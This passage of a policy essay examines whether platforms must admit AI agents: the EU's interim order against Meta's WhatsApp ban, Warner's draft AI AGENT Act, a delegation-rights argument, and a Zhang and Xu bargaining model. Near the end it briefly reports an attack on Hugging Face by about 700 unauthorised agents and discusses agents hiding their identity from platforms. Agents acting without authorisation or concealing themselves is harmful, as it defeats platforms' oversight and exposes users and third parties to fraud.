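The Commission's case starts from its provisional finding that WhatsApp has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. Meta had built the API for other companies and given them access, so the Commission treated the ban as refusing rivals access to infrastructure they already relied on. Ribera said the fee was so high it was "not economically sustainable for competitors", which left Meta AI as the only assistant that could realistically operate on WhatsApp. Chan (2026) noted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that she gave no further details.

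If Meta charged a hypothetical 5 cents per reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost an assistant's maker $30 a month. A free assistant would have no income from that user to cover the fee, and one with a $20 monthly subscription would lose $10. If Meta AI paid the same fee, the money would only move from one part of Meta to another. Reddit's API price put Apollo in a similar position in 2023, but no competition authority stepped in.

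Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. Its objection about who pays is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the fee had to be too high for smaller assistant providers.

The Commission published its full decision on October 20. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The first argument also matters for access terms as a control, because a ban would barely have restrained assistants that could do without WhatsApp. A platform's terms restrain outsiders most when those outsiders depend on the platform, which is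 also when a competition authority is most likely to object.

Turkey's competition board also decided on May 14 to investigate how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it imposed an interim measure, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026).

The EU order protects known companies that use an official interface, but it doesn't cover an agent that operates a person's own WhatsApp account. Since the order restores the old terms, Meta can presumably still act against an assistant that breaks them, such as one that sends spam. The order also depends on Meta's dominance, so it offers little help to an agent that a furniture shop or a small airline turns away. The Commission considered harm to competition, not whether the assistants were safe.

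Three months after the order, Meta was on the other side of the same dispute, when Amazon banned its Muse agent.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The detailed rules described here come from the draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found the same main parts in the introduced version.

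The draft applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. It covers shops, social networks, and personal finance, messaging and AI services, so a popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, but Williams-Sonoma probably wouldn't and could keep refusing agents.

Each user of a large platform would have a "right of delegation", meaning a right to appoint an agent to shop, post, manage content or change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent could do no more than the user could. To buy running shoes:

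1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, possibly by attesting that its agent meets the law's duties.
2. The customer authorises the agent for a limited task.
3. The agent connects to an interface that the shop maintains for agents. The shop checks the agent's registration and the customer's permission, perhaps with signed requests.
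4. The agent places the order and keeps a record that the customer can inspect.
5. The customer can withdraw the permission at any time, and the shop receives notice.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes this interface as a separate "door" and points out that the bill doesn't cover agents that control the user's own browser. The bill therefore wouldn't settle the dispute over Comet, but it would take away much of Amazon's freedom, left intact by the Ninth Circuit, to regulate access through user terms, at least for registered agents.

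Registered agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee. They could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, use the user's data for advertising or hand their authority to another agent without express permission. No contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking them.

A platform could refuse or revoke access on four grounds:

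- The agent's provider has not registered.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.
- The customer has withdrawn consent.
- The agent fails the platform's privacy or security standards. The platform can set these only as far as is reasonably necessary to address a threat, and must file them with the FTC, which publishes them.

A platform that refused an agent under the last ground would have to give the provider its reasons and report them to the FTC. The provider would have 14 days (a figure the draft marks as provisional) to fix the problem, and the platform could keep the agent out until the problem was fixed. The provider could also appeal, and the FTC could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by the platform's evidence.

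The draft also limits the kind of pricing that Meta tried in WhatsApp. A platform could charge agents that exceed a reasonable level of use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving them access. It could not avoid the duty by redesigning its interface so that agents stopped working. If it connected its own agent to the platform, it would have to give competitors an equivalent connection.

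### Gaps in the bill and its prospects

The registration rule also applies to people who run an agent only for themselves. An estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running in April. If a tenth of them belonged to Americans who all registered on the same day, the FTC and the private certifiers it can appoint would have to evaluate 75 a day to meet the draft's 180-day limit. But most hobbyists would probably never register and would keep using their browsers.

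Davis Wright Tremaine found that the draft bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive room than they expected, and the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider could all say that someone else should bear the loss. Under the draft, a group of government agencies would develop proposals for preventing such harm to businesses.

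Law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the proposal to a 1968 ruling that required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own devices to the network. She supports the aim but doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. An agent's record may list what it did without reliably explaining why. If the agent picks an expensive product, an auditor may be unable to tell whether it misjudged the customer's taste or favored the provider.

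The bill had little chance of passing in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor, and the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a senator would have to introduce it again. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal joined Warner in sponsoring a related bill on communications services, the U.S. Senate's *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (2025). But Warner first proposed that kind of law in 2019, and Congress has never passed it.

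### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues give the philosophical case for such a right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can usually exercise an entitlement through a delegate. The delegate claims no new right of its own and is only a means of using a right that the person already has.
2. An AI agent can be such a delegate. Most earlier bots did things no person could do, often for the private profit of whoever ran them, but an agent can keep to what its user could do by hand.
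3. Blocking agents deprives people of something valuable. Agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.
4. There should therefore be a strong presumption against blocking an authenticated agent that acts with its user's permission.
5. Agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
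6. A platform may still restrict an agent, but only to address a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means available.

The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because some entitlements are personal. A gym member usually can't send a friend instead, even though the friend would use the same machines. Similarly, a platform can say that it offered its service to people acting in person, so an agent needs a permission the user never had. Pattison and colleagues can answer that most platforms wrote their rules against bots before useful agents existed, and that users never had a real chance to negotiate them. Those are reasons to reconsider the rules, but they don't establish that users already have a right to delegate.

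The number of agents also matters. One fan's agent that buys a concert ticket does nothing the fan couldn't do, but if a thousand fans send agents that respond within a second of the sale opening, anyone buying by hand may get nothing. The second premise applies to each agent separately, so it can fail to account for this combined effect. Proportional restriction could still address it. For example, a ticket lottery would remove the advantage of speed without banning agents.

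### Platforms' objections

Platforms object first to the cost of serving agents. The principle of proportional restriction suggests a rate limit or a fee instead of a ban, and Warner's draft takes the same approach. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. But the draft seems to allow fees only for heavy use, so a platform would have to pay to build the interface even if few customers used it.

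Platforms can argue that agents make fraud harder to detect, because software in a customer's account hides the typing and browsing patterns that help them notice a thief. But an agent that identifies itself and carries a limited permission provides better evidence than those patterns do, and a shop can still ask the customer to confirm a large payment. This counterargument is weaker if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the agent would still have valid credentials.

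The argument from delegation is harder to reconcile with privacy when an account contains other people's information. A user may read a friend's messages and may let an agent read them too, but the friend never agreed to let the agent's provider keep a copy. Facebook faced this problem when apps collected data about users' friends, and Warner's office cites Cambridge Analytica as a reason for registration. The draft limits what a provider may do with data it accesses on a user's behalf and bans using it for advertising. These limits help only if someone can check what the provider has kept, and a platform can't inspect the provider's servers.

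The advertising objection is that agents let users receive a service without giving what they normally give in return. A news site may offer free articles because readers see the advertisements, but an agent delivers the article without anyone looking at them. Pattison and colleagues' doubts about this objection have some support, because people already ignore advertisements and a site can charge for access instead. But if many readers sent agents, the site might have to charge everyone, including those who were content to see advertisements. Warner's limit on fees makes this worse, because lost advertising revenue doesn't clearly count as a cost of providing access. The objection is weaker for a shop, which still makes the sale.

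### The Zhang and Xu model

Zhang and Xu treat the same dispute as an investment problem. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each spend money or effort before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up tasks, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform maintains its security and servers. The three parties can't write a contract that covers everything in advance, because agents, websites and threats keep changing.

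A provider that has paid to adapt its agent to a platform faces what economists call a hold-up problem. It can't recover the money by leaving, so the platform can demand a large share of the gains in return for access. A provider that expects this may never build the agent. Something similar happened on WhatsApp, where companies built assistants for an open interface. Meta later banned the assistants, then asked for a fee.

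Zhang and Xu compare three regimes. Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent. Under user control, the user can appoint any agent. Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets a verifiable standard covering areas such as security, rate limits and records, but can refuse one that doesn't.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how certified delegation can beat both alternatives. Suppose a provider can spend $40 to adapt its agent to a shop, which creates $100 of value for the three parties together. The agent also causes $30 of harm to other people, for instance by exposing their data, unless the provider spends another $5 on safeguards.

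The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. If the platform has a veto, there is no gain until all three have joined, so the last to join adds the whole $100. Each party is last in a third of the orders, so each gets about $33. If the platform can't refuse, the user and the provider can create the $100 without its agreement, so they get $50 each and the platform gets nothing.

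| Regime | Provider's share if it builds | Provider spends | Harm to others | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | $33 | $0, because building would lose it $7 | $0 | $0 |
| User control | $50 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| Certified delegation | $50 | $45 | $0 | $55 |

The provider has no reason to buy the safeguards under user control, since other people suffer the harm, but it buys them under certified delegation because it would otherwise lose its protected access.

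The result depends on the cost and quality of certification. If the safeguards and paperwork cost $12 instead of $5, the provider would lose $2 by building the agent, so it wouldn't build one and everyone would again get nothing. If certification prevented less than $5 of the harm, it would cost more than it saved. The platform also gets none of the $100 under the second and third regimes, so it has less reason to maintain the systems that agents rely on. A fee could restore some of that incentive if it were low enough not to recreate the hold-up.

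Zhang and Xu also ran simulations, including one of AI-assisted shopping and one of a closed social network. In these simulations, certified delegation can lead to less deadweight loss than the other two regimes. Deadweight loss here means value lost because parties invest too little or cause avoidable harm. The simulations are illustrative and use assumed values, so they don't estimate how much any real platform or its users would gain.

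In the model, user control looks better where the user and the agent create most of the value, and where agents can bypass a refusal anyway. Platform control looks better where mistakes would mostly hurt third parties or damage shared systems. A shop might therefore have to admit agents that a social network could reasonably refuse.

### Whether a duty to admit agents would weaken access terms

Warner's bill resembles certified delegation and would take some power away from platforms. Amazon can currently turn away an agent without giving a reason. Under the bill, it would need one of the permitted grounds, and the FTC could overrule its judgement about security. Davis Wright Tremaine also asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform.

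The loss of power would matter less in an emergency. A platform that found a security flaw in an agent could block it at once and keep it blocked while the provider worked on a fix. But it couldn't block an agent as malicious after a single fraudulent order, because that ground requires repeated activity. It would instead have to show that the agent had failed a published security standard.

The duty could also strengthen access terms by giving agents a reason to identify themselves. If the law raised the chance of admission to 95% for an agent that identified itself, hiding would become the worse option once the platform caught more than 5% of hidden agents. The platform could then apply rate limits and spending caps to agents it would otherwise never have noticed.

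Some providers would still conceal their agents. The ban on using customers' data for advertising would make registration expensive for a provider that depends on such data. It could instead keep its agent in the customer's browser, which the bill doesn't address and where the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA gives it some protection. Lawmakers could extend the same duties to browser agents, though platforms would still have to recognise those agents to report a breach.

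Blocking the agents that remained hidden would also mean blocking more people for each agent caught. In the earlier example of a shop with a million visits, people made 34% of the visits it blocked. If 15,000 of the 20,000 agent visits moved to the official interface, people would make 67% of the visits blocked on the website. This strengthens the case for asking suspicious visitors to confirm an order instead of blocking them.

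Removal from the register would restrict an agent more widely than a ban by one platform. An agent banned by Amazon today can still go to Walmart, but if the FTC deregistered the agent's provider, every large platform could refuse the agent and would have a public reason to do so.

It would also give the FTC a lot of influence over which agents Americans could use. Goodman worries about this because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies. A president could pressure the FTC to remove a provider for political reasons, or to spare a dangerous one. An appeal to the FTC would do little to help a provider if the FTC was the source of the problem.

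A register would do almost nothing about agents that nobody has authorised. Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he presented his bills. Roughly 700 agents carried out that attack, according to a count by the evaluation group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine cites. They would not have needed an interface for registered agents, and Hugging Face already had every right to refuse them.
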